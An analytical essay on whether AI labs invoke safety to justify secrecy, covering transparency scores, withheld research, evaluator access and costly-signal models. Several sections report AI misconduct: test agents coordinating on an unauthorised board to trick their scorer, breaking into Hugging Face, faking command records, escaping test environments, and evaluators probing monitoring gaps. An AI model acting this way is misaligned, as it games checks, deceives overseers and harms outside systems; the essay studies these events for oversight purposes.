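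But almost any decent act might win somebody's approval, and if every such possibility counts as profit, no observation could favour a safety motive. A reasonable rule is to count a return only when the critic can name who would give it and what it would be worth to the lab. The NSA's approval counts under this rule because the agency can delay a product, but vague admiration from the public doesn't. A cleaner case would be a lab that withholds a dangerous finding no government has asked about, doesn't announce it, and is only later discovered to have done so.

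Because bitcoin's price fell, anyone who knew of the discovery in the summer could have made money by betting against bitcoin before the announcement. None of this coverage reports that the labs or their staff did so. A rating of commercial value should allow for such profits, since information that is useless in a product may still be worth a great deal to traders.

### Harmless information that stays secret

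The opposite question is whether labs keep valuable information secret when releasing it would be harmless, and they clearly do. The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index fell, an early sign of the industry's growing secrecy. Anthropic scored 46 out of 100, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and the image company Midjourney 14 each. Ten of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact, such as energy use, carbon emissions and water use.

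Competitors could use a lab's energy figures, but it is hard to see how anyone could hurt people with them. Energy use gives a rough idea of how much computing went into a model and what it costs to run, which lets an analyst estimate the profit on each customer. The figures could also embarrass a company whose data centres have annoyed local residents. Similarly, if a lab revealed what it pays the people who write and label its training material, rivals could bid for the same workers and journalists could compare the wages with the lab's revenue, but the information wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

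Training data is a slightly harder case. Labs may filter out material on subjects such as biological weapons, and an exact description of what they removed would help others work out what to put back. That could justify silence about the filter, but not about how much of the data came from books, websites or users. Fear of copyright suits or of helping competitors explains that silence far better.

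IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently run an AI business without most of these secrets. The comparison somewhat favors IBM, because it sells mainly to corporate customers, who probably like detailed documentation, and its models don't compete at the frontier, where training details are worth the most. OpenAI might lose much more than IBM by disclosing the same facts.

This secrecy can be a pretext only if the lab gives safety as the reason, and labs mostly don't. Anthropic calls its training data proprietary, which is a commercial reason. Labs have not generally claimed that it would be dangerous to reveal their energy use or what they pay data workers. The important exception is OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which cited both safety and competition for its omissions. But since other labs now keep similar details secret without mentioning danger, OpenAI would probably have withheld them even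 without a safety reason.

### Safety research behind closed doors

Safety research should be the easiest thing for a lab worried about AI risk to share. If the lab believes that a badly controlled model could do great harm, it should want its rivals' models to be well controlled too, and should publish methods that help, even if that puts it at some disadvantage. A lab that keeps its safety research secret should therefore explain why.

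Labs can have good reasons to withhold safety research. A paper on how to get around a model's safeguards is also a set of instructions for doing it. A detailed account of how a lab monitors its models could end up in the training data of later models, which might then be better at evading the monitoring. Some safety research also has commercial value. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour, partly to keep AI systems in line with human wishes. It then helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. A lab could keep a similar technique secret for safety or commercial reasons.

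The best-known evidence that a lab has held back such work is the Financial Times report of April 2025 on Google DeepMind. The newspaper's sources described the six-month embargo, the stricter vetting, and having to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved to be published. One employee said the paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT was blocked over concern that it would look like a hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to DeepMind disputed part of this, saying the lab doesn't block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem.

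The sources were anonymous, and scientists whose papers have been stopped may judge the process unfairly. But if they are right, DeepMind held back papers for reasons of competition, image and diplomacy, and did not use safety as the excuse. The report is therefore weak evidence that DeepMind uses danger as a pretext, but better evidence about the lab's priorities. A lab concerned above all with safety would publish results that make Google's models look less safe than a rival's, because they would be useful to the public and endanger nobody.

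Counting papers might help answer this question. Strauss, Moure and their colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as dealing with safety or reliability. They compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. They found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while attention to problems that appear once people are using the models, such as bias, had declined.

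The study gives a good overview of what companies publish, but it includes no unpublished papers, so it can't measure how many they hold back. A shortage of corporate papers on persuasion, for example, could mean that managers stopped them, that nobody at the company did the research, or that someone did it but never wrote it up. Comparing companies with universities helps a little. If companies published little on a topic that universities studied heavily, suppression would be one plausible explanation, but another would be that universities simply have different interests.

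The study would also have had trouble detecting DeepMind's embargo. Its data end just before the Financial Times published its report, and a six-month delay postpones a paper without removing it from the count. To detect suppression, researchers would need a lab's internal list of finished papers, with the decision on each and the reason for it. They could then see whether the lab withheld papers because they were dangerous or because they were unflattering.

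### How the test misleads

The ratings depend on knowing what an item is worth, and labs often don't know. When Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017, it must have looked like one more good paper. An outsider applying the test that year might have rated it harmless and of modest commercial value, but the design became the basis of an industry. Because of surprises like that, a lab may hide a finding of no apparent value in case it matters one day. An outsider could then wrongly conclude that the lab hid it for fear of some harm.

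Ratings of danger can fail in a similar way, because details that are harmless on their own may be dangerous together. For example, in the days after the NSA's warning, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, looked at which algorithms the agency's guidance had flagged. According to Soghoian, he inferred that the secret discovery might be an attack, using ordinary computers, on a common type of encryption called 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier then passed on word from a source that one of these curves was "broken", a term that cryptographers use more loosely than other people do. An attacker with both hints knows where to start looking, though neither hint is itself an attack.

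The same reasoning makes it easier to defend leaving out the discovery dates. The dates may be more dangerous than they look, because someone could compare them with what is known about each lab's models and estimate how capable a system must be to repeat the work. But a lab could say this about almost any detail. A claim that a detail is dangerous in combination with others is credible only if the lab can say, at least in confidence, what the others are.

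The worst problem is that outsiders can't see most of what labs withhold. They know about the cryptographic weaknesses because the government spoke about them, about the DeepMind papers because scientists talked to a newspaper, and about the cuts to METR's review because Anthropic let METR mention them. Announcements tend to reveal secrets that make a lab look responsible, while leaks tend to reveal ones that make it look bad. A lab that withheld a dangerous finding and never mentioned it would get no credit for doing so.

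For that reason, nobody can say what share of dangerous but unprofitable findings labs withhold, only that they have withheld some. Without giving away any secrets, each lab could publish a yearly count of the finished studies it had held back, with separate counts for danger, competition, legal risk and government requests.

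## Whether labs share the secrets with people who can check the danger

A lab that can't safely publish a finding can still show it to someone who will keep it secret. Government testers can study an attack on encryption without passing it to criminals, so a lab that fears misuse gives up little safety by sharing. It may gain some, because an outsider might notice that the danger is worse than the lab thought or that a safeguard doesn't work. A lab that uses safety as a pretext gains much less from being checked, since the outsider may discover there is no danger.

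A lab's refusal to share its secrets with outside checkers is usually stronger evidence about its motives than agreement would be, because even a purely commercial lab loses little by telling a body that keeps secrets. But a lab sincerely worried about safety might also refuse if the recipient could leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR writes in its *Updates* that it believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a careful lab might still hesitate to give a small organisation its most dangerous material.

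### A scale of disclosure

"Sharing with a safety institute" can mean anything from a meeting to a copy of the model. The table lists kinds of disclosure roughly from least to most revealing, although a lab can skip steps.

| What the lab shares | What a checker can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A briefing | Whether the lab's account makes sense | In 2026 labs told CAISI and the NSA about their progress in code-breaking |
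| The finished model | What an ordinary customer could do with it | Google DeepMind gave AISI its Gemini 3 model before release |
| The model with safeguards reduced or removed | What someone could do after getting round the safeguards | OpenAI gave AISI such versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent |
| Raw chains of thought | How the model reasons before it acts, including any plans to cheat | Four labs gave METR these in early 2026 |
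| Training details | What caused a behaviour, and whether a method would help others to copy it | METR wants outside investigators to be able to analyse training data after serious incidents |
| Weights | Almost anything, since the checker can run and alter the model without the lab | Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek give these to everyone |

Almost any lab would agree to a briefing, because it decides what to say, and refuse to hand over its weights, because a thief who stole them from the institute could both misuse the model and sell copies. A lab's response to requests between these two is better evidence of its motive. For example, testers given a version of the model without safeguards can find out whether the danger exists, and competitors gain nothing from a version they never see. A lab that sincerely warns of that danger has little reason to refuse such access, provided the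 testers are secure.

### What the labs have given AISI and CAISI

OpenAI's work with AISI is among the best documented. A summary by the law firm Burges Salmon describes tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version that can carry out tasks for its user. AISI received variants trained to help with any request, and could read the reasoning of the system that monitors for dangerous conversations. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed its products and monitoring as a result. CAISI found two more flaws in ChatGPT Agent. When it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, about half its trial attacks succeeded. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

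OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with CAISI since August 2024, which CAISI later renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements support testing in classified settings. NIST doesn't name those developers, so for Microsoft and xAI the announcement establishes only that CAISI can test their models before release.

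Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR also placed a staff member inside Anthropic for three weeks, and later placed one inside OpenAI alongside someone from Redwood Research, a safety research group. These visitors tried to defeat the systems that monitor each company's own AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities in both companies' systems.

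All this suggests that labs do show some people what they withhold from the public. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from customers, partly to stop rivals from copying it, yet showed the reasoning to people who could look for misbehaviour. A lab with either motive might do that, but it would have little reason to if its models had no dangerous tendencies to study.

### Who decides what becomes public

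A check reassures the public only if the public hears the result. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a January 2026 exchange in which a member of parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, and said AISI aims to publish results where it can. Under that policy, a lab can refuse access without the public finding out, and a lab that grants access may get no credit for it.

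CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it.

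The four companies covered in METR's report decided which of their private facts METR could reveal. They had no right to approve the report as a whole, though METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. Each could leave the project silently at any point before approving the use of its information, so if a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing a bad result, readers might never have known. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

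A lab therefore risks less by sharing secrets with a checker who can't publish freely than with one who can. It still runs some risk in the United States, where the administration has rejected or pulled back unreleased models after examining them.

### Missed access since Bletchley

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and AI companies would work together to test new models before release. The companies' precise commitments never became public, and AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model.

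The arrangement soon faltered. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, relayed reporting by Politico that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to give AISI access before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice, and that the company was working with AISI on how to do it. AISI gave a more positive account that spring, writing that it had tested one model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. A committee of MPs was less satisfied. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and to report its reasons.

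Google's record later worsened too. The company told Time magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing the model in March 2025, though other outside experts had received it.

These failures are poor evidence of pretext, because the labs were about to sell the models to the public, not keep them secret. A lab that skips a test to meet its launch date may care too little about safety, but it isn't using safety to excuse secrecy. The promise was also vague and AISI was only months old, so some of the trouble in 2024 may have been practical.

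In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations without first submitting it to AISI. This case bears more directly on secrecy, because the company was restricting the model on safety grounds. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, calls this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, although the 2024 reporting suggests otherwise.

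Two weeks later, it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them, which was likely the reason. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had by then declined twice in a month to submit a model.

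*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI regained its access 17 days after the request became public. Narayan was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. But he also told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

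If Anthropic was following a government request, its refusal is weak evidence of its motives. But Jones reports that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which is odd if the policy covered every frontier model. The administration may have treated Mythos more strictly, since it had imposed an export ban on the previous generation over the summer. The request may also have reached the two companies at different times, or Anthropic may have been more willing to comply. The date and wording of the request would help to resolve this.

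### Sharing that the law requires

Sharing is evidence of motive only if the lab could have declined, and in the European Union it often can't. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models there, wherever they are based, and the July 2025 code of practice gives them a recognised way to meet those duties.

A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security must send its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also send a report on the risks and safeguards for each model capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The company has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Most of this counts as a detailed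 written briefing on the scale above.

The Act itself allows the Commission to go further up the scale by demanding documents and evaluating a model through the developer's online service or other technical means, including access to source code. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement for these duties, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect trade secrets, so a company can't easily object that disclosure would help its rivals.

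A lab would file its report whatever its motive. It has slightly more choice about signing the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and requirements that went beyond the Act. But a company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it does. A lab may therefore sign because that is easier, and a refusal may reflect its view of European regulation more than a wish to hide something.

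Voluntary acts that go beyond a lab's legal duties are better evidence. Examples would be sending the AI Office a version of its model without safeguards before anyone asked, or giving AISI the same risk report, which British law doesn't require. The date of the act matters too, because something that was voluntary in 2024 may be compulsory now. California's SB 53 has also made some American disclosures compulsory.

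Labs may also share voluntarily to avoid a law. The White House has asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and each successful voluntary test makes a law look less necessary. A lab might therefore share even if it doesn't much fear its own models. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly asked for independent testing before release, which would be strange if they were sharing only to prevent such a rule.

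### The Hugging Face investigation

The disagreements over independence became acute in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive stated in their reasoning was to learn how the program that scored their tasks worked so that they could trick it. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of a command they ran.

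OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which puts the investigation high on the scale. However, its agreement with the investigators covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, almost entirely within 7–13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry, earlier incidents during training, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Two METR employees and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the opening of their report.

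US Senator Blumenthal (2026) pointed out in a letter to Altman that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, made over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested, and argued for compulsory audits. Experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony.

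The investigators also could not run the model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is a sensible precaution after a model has hacked another company, but it also protects whatever is new in the model's design. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong suspected that OpenAI wanted to protect the design. That suspicion would be much stronger if OpenAI later gave access to its own staff but not to outside investigators.

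Some details favour OpenAI. The investigators were originally due to spend two days on the premises, but the company invited them back twice when their data proved inadequate. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report. They were also able to publish unflattering findings.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. In future investigations of the worst cases, METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Since METR has now asked for specific access, a lab can't explain withholding it by saying that nobody asked, so its response should help show whether its secrecy is about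 safety.

### Ties between evaluators and labs

Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough for their approval to count. Olson reports that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the labs' models for free, and take money from funders worried about human extinction. When Anthropic suggested METR as a possible outside evaluator for the industry, sceptics pointed to many financial and personal ties between the two and said competitors would never accept it.

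METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. That is small compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments METR had raised in the previous six months. METR probably depends on the labs more for access than for money. It can't study unreleased models without their permission, and a lab that disliked one report could decline to take part in the next.

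METR acknowledges that the need for good working relationships influenced the design of its four-lab assessment, including the option to leave silently, and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledging a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents on a fixed fee also believed in their valuations, even though these were biased.

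The investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though that model had taken part in the incident and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. In one case the AI analysis failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and the investigators had to correct it.

Government testers have other weaknesses. AISI is much better funded than its American counterpart, CAISI, which receives $10 million a year, but both depend on the labs' goodwill. CAISI is also part of an administration that wants American AI companies to succeed. An evaluator that didn't need the labs' permission or favour would be more convincing, but that independence would probably require legislation.

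### What a lab gains from being checked

The obvious objection to this test is that labs give up little by sharing and gain a good deal. A lab can advertise that a government or an independent group has examined its model. Experts and former government evaluators interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Governments are also customers. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. CAISI belongs to a different department and doesn't award those contracts, but a company that wants to sell to the government has a reason to cooperate when CAISI asks to test a model.

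The usual reply is that sharing is risky for a lab because an evaluator may contradict it. Evaluators sometimes do. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research, and it found gaps in both companies' monitoring.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because most of these findings were that the models or safeguards were worse than the lab had hoped. Such findings embarrass the lab, but they also support its claim that AI is dangerous, and the lab gets free security testing. A lab using safety as a pretext risks exposure only if the evaluator can announce that a withheld item is harmless. Labs seldom take that risk, since evaluators mostly test what a model can do and rarely judge whether a particular secret needs keeping. A lab could let an institute read its withheld papers or redacted passages and publish a one-line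 verdict on each, without revealing the contents. Agreeing to that would be much better evidence of a safety motive than another round of model testing.

Confirming that the danger is real would not establish the lab's motive for secrecy. AISI's tests of Claude Mythos, for example, measured what the model could do, not why Anthropic restricted it. A finding that the secret is harmless would reveal more about the motive, because it would mean the lab had been either mistaken or insincere, and the lab's reaction might show which. A lab that had made an honest mistake could publish the item or admit that it was keeping it secret for commercial reasons.

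Byrne's request for the unredacted METR report could produce such a verdict. If Anthropic hands over the redacted passages and the committee finds nothing that would speed up other developers, White's safety argument fails and the commercial explanation remains. If the committee agrees that the passages are dangerous, Anthropic was right to keep them from the public, whatever its motive.

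## Whether secrecy and caution cost the lab anything

Outsiders who can't examine a secret can still ask what the lab loses by keeping it. If a precaution drives away customers or lets a rival get ahead, the lab presumably had a reason to accept the loss, and an obvious possibility is that it believes the danger is real. Economists and political scientists call this kind of act a costly signal, meaning one that shows intent because a sender without that intent would not find it worth the loss. A large loss isn't enough by itself to show a safety motive, because companies also spend heavily for commercial reasons, as they do on advertising.

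### Job applicants and heads of state

The standard example comes from Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*. Some applicants are worth 1 unit to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. Each level of education costs the less productive applicants 1 unit and the more productive ones half a unit. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches level y* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studies ends up with 2 − y*, which beats the basic wage of 1 only if y* is below 1. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − y*/2, which beats it if y* is below 2. Education therefore separates the two groups when

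1 < y* < 2

The employer learns nothing if it asks for less, because everyone studies, or if it asks for more, because nobody does. The signal works because it is easier to acquire for people who have the quality the employer wants. Spence adds in a footnote that a signal of one ability may fail as a signal of another.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied similar reasoning to governments. A leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. A leader can also tie their own hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal, although he notes that this doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

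### When a lab's sacrifice is informative

Suppose an AI lab takes a precaution that costs it C. If people believe the lab is acting for safety, it gains B, such as goodwill from regulators, easier recruitment or press attention. A lab with a safety motive also places a value V on the harm it expects the precaution to prevent. For a lab with a purely commercial motive, V is zero.

The commercial lab takes the precaution if B is greater than C. The lab with a safety motive takes it if B + V is greater than C. Only one of them acts, and the act separates the two, when

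B < C < B + V

Suppose, with invented numbers, that withholding a model costs a lab $30 million and being seen as sincere about safety is worth $10 million. A purely commercial lab would lose $20 million by withholding the model, so it releases the model. A lab worried about harm also values avoiding that harm at $40 million, so it comes out $20 million ahead by its own reckoning and withholds the model. Anyone who sees a lab withhold the model can therefore infer that the lab has a safety motive.

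Now suppose the lab announces its decision and the news excites investors, which raises B to $45 million. Withholding the model still costs $30 million, so the commercial lab gains $15 million by doing it. Both labs therefore withhold the model, and the decision no longer shows whether a lab's motive is safety or profit. The sacrifice would have to cost between $45 million and $85 million to separate the labs again.

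Above the upper limit, a lab that refuses the cost may still be sincere. With B back at $10 million, for example, neither lab would accept a cost of $70 million. V covers only the harm this precaution would prevent, which may be far less than the harm the lab fears. The essay *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, and that its staff and computing power would probably go elsewhere. If so, even a lab that feared great harm might see little point in stopping alone.

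In some cases, no price separates a sincere lab from an insincere one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive state gains more from being believed than a restrained one does, because it can wait until it is strong and then exploit the trust. A lab that planned to abuse public trust later would be in a similar position. If being believed were worth $60 million to that lab, and the worried lab still had a B of $10 million and a V of $40 million, the insincere lab would outbid the worried one.

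To apply the condition, an outsider should start with the cost the lab expected when it made the decision, since an unforeseen loss doesn't show what the lab was willing to give up. The outsider should then subtract any saving that an uncaring company would also make, such as avoiding a lawsuit. To identify who might reward the lab, the outsider can follow *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) and look at the whole system, including workers, universities, think tanks and governments. V is the hardest quantity to estimate, but checking whether C was clearly larger than B is often enough.

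### Four ways to pay

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. Two come from Fearon, and the political scientist Kai Quek derived the other two by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes it.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's example for AI | A possible version for a secretive lab |
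|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | A promise to stop training at a stated level of danger |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does next | Large investments in testing facilities | Scrapping a finished model |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems | Extra monitoring for as long as it trains models |
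| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some of the cost through its later conduct | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | A deposit that it gets back if reviewers confirm that its secrets are dangerous |

Real signals often combine several kinds of cost. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, gives the example of a nuclear base that the United States builds in a country it has promised to defend, where the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. In Quek's experiments, sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made signals more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. These results concern what audiences believe, which may be wrong, so an insincere lab could use them too.

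Patell and Guest explain that sunk and installment costs give the sender no reason to keep its word, because they are the same whether or not it does. A sender that intends to cheat can incur these costs and cheat later. Tied hands and reducible costs do give the sender a reason to keep its word, provided that the penalty is larger than the gain from cheating.

### The delay of Claude

CSET's researchers applied these ideas to two AI companies. OpenAI published a long system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Specialists liked it, but the researchers judged that it did little to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT had set off a rush among competitors, including Google, which created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster.

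Anthropic, by contrast, had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and held it back until March 2023. The researchers praised Anthropic for being willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. They classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic was giving up future revenue it could not recover. They also wrote that Anthropic aimed to encourage responsible norms across the industry rather than win a larger market share later. But this assumes the motive that the delay was supposed to help establish.

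Dario Amodei gave the same reason on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said an early release could have pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that he thinks Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

That loss was probably much larger than the one Anthropic expected. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly low-key "research preview", so few people in 2022 can have known how much a public chatbot would be worth. Anthropic may also have lacked the staff and chips to serve millions of users, in which case it would have expected to lose even less by waiting. B was probably modest too, since Anthropic could hardly have counted on the credit it has since earned for the delay from policy researchers and podcast listeners. The delay is reasonable evidence of a safety motive,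 though weaker than Amodei's account of the cost suggests.

The CSET report is better known for the trouble it caused at OpenAI, where its co-author Helen Toner sat on the board. Futurism, citing an email seen by the New York Times, reports that Sam Altman reprimanded Toner and said the paper put the company at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight", he wrote. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker report that Altman then tried to have Toner removed and misrepresented some directors' views to the others in the process. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative.

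The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days, after staff and OpenAI's partner Microsoft pressed for it, and Toner lost her board seat. According to Fortune (2024), Toner later said that Altman had lied to other directors after the paper appeared, but also that the four directors who voted to fire him had lost trust in him over several years. The paper was therefore at most the last of several causes. Altman's email suggests that B can be large. He thought an unfavourable comparison in a think-tank report could harm OpenAI with a regulator, so a reputation for caution must have been worth something to the company.

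### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a halt to any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

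Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it did smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. It had also expanded its automated monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running of models) being monitored, though OpenAI said the figure varied substantially between jobs.

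In the CSET report's terms, the two-week pause was a sunk cost and the monitoring is an installment cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports outside estimates that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, which is a separate expense. As a rough upper figure for the pause, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks, at an assumed $2 an hour each, would have wasted about $67 million. However, OpenAI could use idle chips for something else, and work on its commercial products continued. The larger loss was probably two weeks of progress in a close race.

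But OpenAI had strong reasons to pause even if it cared only about money. Its agents' attack in July had reached Hugging Face and four other services, and a second break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and harsher laws. Similarly, a chemical company's decision to shut a plant after an explosion can be explained without assuming goodwill. Given the expected cost of another incident, the pause may have had a net cost close to zero or even saved OpenAI money. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its announcement lists the incident first among the reasons for urgency.

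OpenAI was also keeping a promise in its framework to pause development when a model reached the Critical level, to allow time for more safeguards. It first published the framework in December 2023, when no model was near that level and OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making the promise. By 2026 breaking the promise would have been embarrassing, especially with officials and journalists already asking about Hugging Face. Keeping it is still mild evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI could have declared that Astra fell short of the threshold. Instead, the day after concluding that it could not rule the danger out, OpenAI announced this.

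If a lab with a safety motive would have paused in these circumstances with probability 0.95, and a commercial lab with probability 0.75, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3 in favour of a safety motive. These probabilities are guesses. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports real alarm among researchers, and Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety. But both would be likely after such an incident whatever the company's priorities.

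Competitors didn't follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic could present itself as the company that didn't need to stop, which suggests that a pause can also damage a lab's reputation. Such damage would lower B and make OpenAI's decision somewhat more informative.

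### What became of the paused training

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the slowdown, and at first only to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it came from OpenAI's largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 chips. This run was probably separate from the one OpenAI had put on hold, because Astra already existed on 7 August, while OpenAI was still calling the held run "planned" on 18 August.

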